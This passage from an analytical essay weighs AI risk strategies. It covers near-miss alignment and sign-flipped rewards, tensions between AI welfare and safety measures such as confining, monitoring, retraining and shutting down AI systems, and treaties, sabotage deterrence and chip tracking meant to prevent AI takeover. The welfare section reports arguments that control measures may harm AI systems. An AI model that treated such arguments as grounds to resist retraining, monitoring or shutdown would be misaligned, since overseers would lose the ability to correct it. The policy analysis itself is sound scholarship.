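On the same factual assumptions, plain obedience still helps by the standard of survival and harms by the standard of liberty if it makes AI takeover less likely and lasting dictatorship more likely. As with chip licences, good safeguards could raise the break-even ratio so high that few people would have reason to oppose obedient AI, but nobody has shown that refusals and audits work that well.

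### Near misses

If the aim is to reduce suffering, an AI that has almost learned human values could be worse than one that has learned none. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering and credits discussions with Lukas Gloor and others, calls this a "near miss". An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create beings that can suffer, but one that valued minds in a slightly wrong way might create enormous numbers of them.

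In the first of Tomasik's two examples, somebody builds an AI with a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI skillfully pursues the worst possible outcome. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and makes creatures that suffer from depression or anxiety. He considers the first a toy example and the second only a little more realistic.

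Errors of the first kind do happen. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email about the chairman's account was genuine. A colleague who meant to type "illegitimate" typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm. In 2019 OpenAI reported that a programming mistake had reversed the reward while it was training a version of GPT-2, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had scored lowest.

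The argument assumes that an AI indifferent to people would cause relatively little suffering, that an AI with slightly wrong values (a near miss) can cause a great deal, and that alignment work turns indifferent AIs into near misses more often than it turns near misses into successes. There would be no near misses if people did no alignment work or did it perfectly. The danger is greatest somewhere in between, so the effect of more research depends on which side of that peak the world is on.

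Suppose that research takes 10 percentage points of probability away from indifferent AI, and that a share q of them goes to near misses and the rest to full success. If a near miss contains k times as much suffering as an indifferent AI would cause, and full success contains none, the research increases expected suffering when

q × k > 1

That means more than 2 of the 10 points for k = 5, but only a hundredth of a point for k = 1,000.

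The argument gets its force from very large values of k. Tomasik supposes, for example, that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, so if the chance of a sign error is greater than one in a million, the teaching does more expected harm than good. The argument doesn't apply to happiness, even though happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, because an AI that minimised it would have little to destroy.

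All three premises are open to doubt. An indifferent AI might simulate suffering minds because doing so was useful for research, and nothing in its goals would stop it. Tomasik himself points out that a near-miss AI might at least avoid the worst cruelty. The title of Sotala and Gloor (2017), *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, makes clear that the same technology could produce such suffering or prevent it.

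The second premise depends heavily on the sign error. Engineers can guard against this by using error-correcting memory, having independent teams specify the goal, and running simple checks before giving a system any power. Today's models have no single formula for human values that one mistake could reverse, although the reward used in training does have a sign, as OpenAI found.

The third premise is probably the weakest. Developers already train AI on human language and human goals, because customers want systems that do what they ask. Total indifference was therefore never likely, and near misses are the main thing careful research can reduce. Defenders of the argument can answer that nobody knows where the danger peaks, and that a system may have to come very close to human values before the danger falls.

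Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than other failures. He thinks people who fear them would do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research in general. One precaution is to keep an AI's first goals limited and leave out any full description of human values, which an error could invert.

If everyone accepts that q × k is greater than 1, the research would still be good by the survival criterion, because it would reduce the chance that AI kills or disempowers everyone, but bad by the suffering criterion. Most disagreement, however, is about q and k, among people who all want to prevent suffering.

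*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that, even without an accident, aligning AI with society's present values would risk locking in their flaws. People tolerate great suffering among farmed animals, for example, and an obedient AI could help them do the same on a much larger scale. Someone who judges by flourishing might call a future with a trillion happy beings and ten billion miserable ones a triumph, while someone who judges by suffering might call it a disaster, even if they agreed on the numbers. This reversal is more robust than the near-miss one because it requires only that the two people weigh happiness and misery differently.

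### When the AI might be the victim

None of the six criteria directly covers whether people treat AI systems well. The suffering criterion applies only if those systems can suffer, and the fairness criterion applies only to people and countries. AI welfare therefore requires another standard, under which success includes not mistreating any AI system that is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Nobody knows whether any AI system is or will be one.

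In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with Toni Sims, compared safety measures with the way people treat one another. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. Doing this to a person would need a very strong justification. Long, Sebo and Sims concluded that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension. They recommended looking for measures that serve both and preparing for the conflicts that remain.

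*AI Welfare Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems might realistically have welfare in the near term under every major theory of well-being. They may have desires, for instance, that restrictions on their behaviour could frustrate. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, might also harm them. The paper describes the conflict between AI welfare and safety as partial and proposes three tentative policies for AI companies.

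Even a small chance of welfare can matter when a system has many copies. If the chance is 1%, a practice that affects ten million copies is as bad in expectation as one that affects 100,000 beings who certainly have welfare. But the 1% figure is a guess, and so is the assumption that each copy counts as a separate being. Someone with the same values who put the chance at one in a billion would reach a very different verdict.

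*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best measures for protecting people from AI also protect AI. It accepts that there are real tensions between the two goals, but warns that dwelling on them could make people overlook these shared measures. Better tools for understanding a model's internal workings are a likely example, since they might show whether it is hiding a dangerous goal and where to look for anything like distress, if it has any. Alignment can also help both sides, because a system that wants to do its work has fewer desires for restrictions to frustrate.

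This last point doesn't satisfy everyone. If a company can design a being to enjoy serving it, the being's contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. Companies could avoid the problem by not building systems that might be moral patients, but this is difficult because nobody can tell which systems those are and companies are competing to build more capable ones.

People who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts on a strategy. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI system can suffer, that confining it causes suffering, and that confinement lowers the chance of takeover by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who judged only by human survival would approve of confinement, but someone who gave great weight to AI welfare might not, depending on how many systems suffered and how badly.

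Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the ethics of digital minds, has questioned whether the two dangers mirror each other. In an 80,000 Hours podcast discussion quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, he argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. The system that took over needn't care about the others and might use them as ruthlessly as any person would. If he is right, people concerned for AI have their own reason to prevent a takeover, and the reversal disappears for measures that do so, though not for restrictions or retraining meant only to make the systems more profitable.

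## International enforcement of AI limits, 2025 to 2026

If nobody can build an AI system strong enough to take over, or to help a person take over, it matters less whom AI systems obey. Governments could try to prevent anyone from building such a system by jointly capping the computing used to train any model. They would need a register of the chip clusters that could exceed the cap, inspectors with access to those chips, and penalties that would deter governments from cheating.

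People who judge by survival have the most to gain from such a system. Those who judge by liberty worry about whoever runs it.

### A treaty written out in full

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They describe their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

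The draft sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |

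The cap is strict, at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the US order of October 2023 required companies to report a training run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company judged safe enough to publish, took about five times as many operations to train as the cap allows. People could keep using existing models but couldn't retrain one with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict how much computing would produce a dangerous system.

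The register would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, report them, and move the smaller ones into data centres that inspectors can watch. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show whether the chips were running finished models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could request a surprise inspection.

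The draft restricts research as well as computing hardware. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed cap on computing would gradually stop working. Governments would therefore have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, which could include ways to make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. They would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

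An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system. It would appoint the head of a technical body that keeps the register and proposes changes to the limits. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

The penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to publicly explain its purpose and stop once the threat was gone, and the Council would review the attack. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would also cover countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

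The draft is weakest against the two countries most able to cheat, the United States and China. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, and no rule stops a member from voting on its own case, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The two could still monitor each other through their intelligence services, and there would still be inspectors at declared sites.

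### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that threats of sabotage could restrain states even without a shared institution. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. They could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try to build superintelligence.

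Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks. They describe a situation they think may soon exist between major powers and propose ways to make it stable.

| | MIRI draft | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as going too far | Published limits | Whatever alarms a rival |
| How others find out | Register, inspectors, whistle-blowers and spies | Mostly spies |
| Who may use force | Any member, with a review afterwards | Any state that is able to |
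| Watch kept on ordinary companies and researchers | Extensive | None that the scheme itself requires |

MAIM is more attractive by the liberty criterion (last row) because it requires no common register or ban on research and leaves several rival powers in place. Its weakness is that states might disagree about what justifies an attack. With a published limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, both sides at least know the threshold in advance.

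*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's as precedents for sabotage. It adds that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could sabotage it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides down, but points out that better monitoring and security might eventually make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and every dispute over a data centre would risk war. Someone who judges strategies by near-term harm would therefore have a reason to prefer inspections, while someone who judges them by survival might accept the danger if they thought a treaty was unattainable.

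### The case for watching everyone

The broadest argument for enforcement is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that almost certainly devastates civilisation unless the world is governed very differently. An example would be a way for one person to make a virus that kills billions. Ordinary policing would be inadequate because it mostly punishes people after the harm is done.

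The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies. Governments could restrict technological development, ensure that no large population has the usual wide range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. The last two together amount to surveillance of nearly everybody and an authority that no country can defy.

Bostrom did not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, corrects the common impression that Bostrom simply recommends a surveillance state. Bostrom wrote that the strength of the case for surveillance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true, and he also discussed the dangers of surveillance.

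Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that if only the United States stopped development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that covers every country and lasts as long as safety research needs, possibly decades.

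The argument for a halt could fail even by the survival criterion. If a secret project evaded inspectors after careful developers had stopped, the first superintelligence might come from whoever was most willing to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might someday have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Whether an imperfect halt is better than none depends on how much secret development it misses, so people who care only about survival can disagree about it.

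### What a tighter limit costs

A lower limit on unregistered chips makes cheating slower. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the treaty allows. That is about 11,700 days of work for a single chip, so a cheat with N chips would need

11,700 / N days

to reach the cap. Suppose that a secret run has a 5% chance of exposure each month, and that the number of innocent owners with more than N chips is 1,000,000 / N. Both of these are invented. If the cheat uses the largest group of chips that escapes the register, the results are as follows.

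| Largest unregistered group of chips | Time for a secret run to reach the cap | Chance of exposure before then | Innocent owners on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 months | 18% | 10,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | 71% | 62,500 |
| 8 | 4 years | 91% | 125,000 |

Each step down the table catches more cheats but affects more innocent owners per additional cheat caught. Going from 1,000 chips to 100 affects about 570 more innocent owners for each extra percentage point of exposure. Going from 100 to 16 affects about 990 more, and from 16 to 8 about 3,000 more. Someone who judges by survival alone would choose the last row or go further, while someone who also counts the intrusion would stop earlier, although both accept the same numbers.

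Small groups of chips are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A violator could also spread a training run over several small sites. The draft therefore counts sites joined by fast connections as one group and restricts research into training over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained smaller models over slow connections.

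Progress in algorithms makes the choice worse. If the computing developers need falls by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to fewer than 2 after two, for cheating to still take two years. By the invented rule, the register would include about 190,000 innocent owners after one year and 560,000 after two. Scher and colleagues think home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider it morally undesirable to monitor them. Their proposed ban on research is partly a way to avoid this. It would protect the privacy of computer owners by restricting what a smaller number of scientists may study.

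The number of people monitored depends on how broadly governments define AI scientists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

### An enforcer nobody can leave

In 2008, long before anyone drafted an AI treaty, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the danger of such systems on the website Econlib. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He considered totalitarianism a greater threat than the catastrophes people might want a world government to prevent, and warned that turning to one for protection could bring totalitarianism about.

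Past totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Caplan pointed out in a 2005 Econlib post that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Both countries also had rivals whose citizens lived better, which gave their leaders a reason to change and their people somewhere to flee. A world government would have no such rivals. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet".

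The MIRI draft would let members keep their own laws and police and would give its technical body no army, so it would not create a world government. But it would make restrictions harder to avoid by moving abroad. Today, a scientist who can't publish in one country can usually move to another. Under the draft, every member would enforce the same ban, and countries outside the treaty would have trouble getting chips. If the United States and China agreed to use the register or the research ban against people they both disliked, no third country would have the power to stop them.

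*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks permanent tyranny below its highest-priority problems because several unlikely things would have to happen first. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or control of a great power or world government, and then entrench itself. This is a fair reason to assign a low probability, but a system for enforcing AI limits makes the early steps easier, since a regime could take over its register, inspectors and accepted right to use force instead of building them.

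Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the danger is much greater without it. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. On this forecast, a halt reduces the danger of both takeover and dictatorship, so people who judge by liberty should support it too. Much of their disagreement with Caplan's side is therefore about facts.

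Scher and colleagues' reply is weaker for the period after the halt than for the halt itself. One condition they suggest for lifting the halt is a single AI project under global monitoring. That project might then have no competitors and have the backing of the governments that had spent decades enforcing the halt. They suggest that leaders could also require a solution to the concentration of power first, but their draft leaves that decision to the leaders.

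Suppose a treaty halved a 10% chance of extinction but doubled Caplan's 5% chance of lasting totalitarianism. Extinction would become 5 percentage points less likely and totalitarianism 5 points more likely, so whether the treaty helped would depend on which outcome is worse. The example only shows how close the balance could be, because Caplan's figure covers a thousand years and totalitarianism from any cause.

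Loss of liberty might also make survival less likely. Bayesian Investor's *Global catastrophic risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, highlights its claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. An enforcer that began by preventing superintelligence might therefore miss the next danger, with nobody free to point it out.

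### Who gets a vote

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory.

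An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep building frontier models and stopped everyone else would have the same fault. The MIRI draft avoids this because its cap applies to all members, including these two, and the United States would even give up its lead.

The treaty gives its members unequal power. Only the Council can amend it, while other members can make recommendations. If a university in Kenya wanted to train a modest model with 2 × 10²² operations, it would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Kenya would have no vote on the limit, the list of approved methods or who heads the technical body. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections, which would mostly benefit countries with large centres of this kind. The treaty would also allow data centres to be bombed in countries that had refused to sign it.

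As with Amodei's coalition of democracies, someone who judges by fairness could object to the treaty even if the two powers used these rights wisely. The treaty could therefore help by one standard and harm by another.

Deterrence by sabotage does no better by this standard, because only states capable of sabotage have any influence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) is somewhat fairer. It proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would agree on computing limits with all the signatories. But it could also lower a limit when algorithms improved, so much would depend on who controlled it.

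### The record of nuclear inspection

Supporters of AI treaties often point to the IAEA. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Governments that distrust each other have accepted this for decades, so known industrial sites can be monitored for a long time without stopping their legitimate work.

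Undeclared sites are much harder to find. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA investigate secret nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same help, which would make it dependent on the few countries with the best intelligence agencies.

Penalties have had mixed results. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its programme. Iran stayed in the treaty throughout but has faced sanctions, the Stuxnet computer attack that destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. A 2015 agreement also limited its programme. Force delayed the programme at times, but the conflict over it has lasted more than two decades.

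People generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. Nobody knows how many there would be without it, since some countries might have decided against nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a treaty, acknowledge that precedents show such measures can be put into practice but don't show that they will work for AI.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the five nuclear states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in having nuclear weapons, and the world has survived this. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of one superintelligence, by any country outside their proposed treaty, to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so by their standard an AI treaty that worked as well as the NPT would have failed four times.

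The comparison also has technical limits. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which take large facilities to produce and can't be copied over the internet. Large groups of chips resemble those facilities fairly well, but algorithms do not. The IAEA also has no experience checking that scientists around the world have stopped working on an idea.

### Three ways to limit the enforcer

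More people might accept enforcement if its powers were temporary, very narrow, or shared by several independent parties, though each of these safeguards has a weakness.

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Members would meet every three years to review it, but it would change only if the United States and China agreed. With a sunset clause, its powers would lapse unless members voted to keep them. Experience with such clauses is discouraging. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, several limits were due to end after 10 to 15 years, and opponents objected that Iran could wait until then. A state planning to build superintelligence could likewise train staff and prepare sites while it waited for an AI treaty to expire.

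A better version might require frequent votes to renew the intrusive parts, such as the monitoring of researchers, while keeping the cap and the chip register until members voted to end them. Officials would have to justify the monitoring regularly, but a failed renewal vote would not immediately start a race. The cap would still weaken if the research ban lapsed, because algorithms would improve again.

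Rivalry between the United States and China makes divided powers look stronger, since each would have a reason to expose the other's abuses abroad, but neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens at home, where most of the surveillance would take place. Each can also veto surprise inspections of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled those inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. Adopting that rule, and adding members that don't depend on either power, would help by the survival, liberty and fairness criteria. But the two powers would have to give up their vetoes, and they might refuse to sign.

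The treaty's narrow scope is the hardest part to maintain. The draft exempts small groups of chips, encourages research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, and forbids members to use an attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. But it presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Its drafters admit that its definition of AI might be too broad, and the technical body can propose moving the boundary of forbidden research. Even honest officials would have to widen the scope if algorithms kept improving. The treaty is therefore likely to stay narrow only if its research ban works, which is the part with the least precedent.

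### From the July letter to the Shenzhen summit

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for enforcement tools. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The signers included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company. They feared that competition and the automation of AI research would together make progress too fast to manage. They asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let governments control the pace of automated AI development.

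The letter asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't propose a cap, date or penalty. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that governments should be able to. The signers work for the companies that any limit would bind.

The American and Chinese governments have moved towards talks on AI, but not towards limits. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

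On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors, although neither government has promised to admit the other's inspectors.

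The leaders' positions were further apart when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. It reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes warm relations between the two men and continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls.

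The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes beyond a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. It could reduce the danger of accidental war, but it doesn't limit how powerful AI may become, and Bessent didn't describe any way to check compliance.

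Scher and colleagues imagined a treaty coming in stages. The two leaders would first make a joint declaration, then their officials would set up secure channels and warn each other before large training runs. Verified limits would come later. By late November 2026, the two governments had a channel and something close to a declaration, but had not announced any duty to warn each other about training runs. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

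The MIRI draft would also let members sell AI chips to one another by default, because inspectors would monitor how buyers used them. The United States was still restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China when the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

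## Tracking exported AI chips by law, 2025 to December 2026

American export controls apply when a company sells a chip, but the buyer can move it afterwards. A company in Malaysia, for example, can buy AI servers legally and send them on to China without the manufacturer finding out. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their advanced AI chips are. By December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Its requirements for chips are much lighter than those of the licences and flexHEG processors described earlier, because a tracked chip keeps working wherever it goes.

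### Estimates of smuggling

In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

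Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten such schemes, which together give a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess what share of smuggling nobody has detected:

total = known chips ÷ (1 − undetected share)

In a hypothetical case where investigators know of 60,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 120,000 if half of all smuggling goes undetected and 600,000 if 90% does. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, gives Epoch AI's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025, counted in chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Smuggled chips might make up as much as a third of China's computing capacity.

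Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". It told reporters that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases include only smuggling that was caught, so they can't show that the rest is small.

### What a reply time proves

The main method in the debate is ping-based location verification, which works by timing a chip's reply:

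1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that its owner can't read, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the exchange took 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most

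200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, since even Hainan, the large island in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km away. A smuggler can't fix this by leaving a device in Singapore to pass messages to a chip in Hainan, because the detour would take at least 20 milliseconds. A direct radio link, at nearly the full speed of light, would still cover no more than 1,500 km in the time allowed.

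The test can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Cables take indirect routes and networks get congested, so a reply that takes 30 milliseconds might come from southern China or from a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur. Near a border, the server must be close to the chip, and the chip must reply quickly. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip beside a server there must reply within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it is in Vietnam, and each millisecond it spends on the signature adds 100 km of uncertainty. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a computer in Singapore could then reply for a chip in Shenzhen.

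Satellite positioning is more precise than timing a chip's replies, but its signals are hard to receive inside data centres. It is also easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses registered in China, but warned that a proxy can make traffic from elsewhere appear to come from there.

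The CSET researchers reviewed five categories of methods and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four standards. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. Feldgoise said that timed replies have serious limitations, that inspectors should follow up on the results, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the method would deter.

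Repeated checks matter because chips that have not been diverted sometimes fail to respond too. Suppose, using invented figures, that exporters have sold a million chips, that diverted chips never respond, and that 2% of the others miss any given check because of repairs or network faults.

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips among those that miss one check | Diverted chips among those that miss two |
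|---|---|---|
| 3% | 61% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 13% | 88% |

If smuggling is as rare as Nvidia suggests, most chips that miss a single check have not been smuggled. A second check removes nearly all of these false alarms if the missed checks have unrelated causes. But chips in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet will miss every check, and then only a visit can show whether they were smuggled.

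Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. The US government addressed this problem separately with a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires export licences for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

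### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Eight House members, four from each party, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. The original text required exported chips to have a security mechanism within 180 days. House drafts then loosened the bill. One from July added periodic on-site audits to the list of acceptable mechanisms, and another from August gave the Commerce Department a year.

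On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a revised version of the Chip Security Act. It would let the Commerce Department choose among roughly four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits or inventories, signed statements from companies, and timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the revised deadlines with the original ones. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training but quotes the clauses in full.

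| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires the stronger ones it finds appropriate | Must | May, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

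These are the latest permitted dates, and Commerce could move faster, but the last one falls at the very end of Amodei's critical period.

The choice of verification methods may weaken the law more than the deadlines do. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrive. A signed statement is weaker, because a company that lies about its chips will also lie on the form. CSET's researchers would let companies use any method that meets four standards, and they found that inventory tools fail the one on security. Yet the version in the December defence package would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. A lenient Commerce Department could therefore accept methods that CSET's analysis suggests would catch few careful smugglers.

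The flexibility is reasonable because some military and commercial data centres have no internet connection, and audits are the obvious way to check them. It also keeps the law cheap. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected companies' costs to stay below the threshold that federal law sets for expensive mandates.

The bill gained momentum from a scandal at Nvidia. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to someone US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. American prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, which it denies. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On the day he returned,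 Cotton called on Congress to pass the Act.

Eastland reported on 4 December that the Act had gone into the annual defence package with few changes. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and Congress had not voted on it.

### Nvidia's changing position

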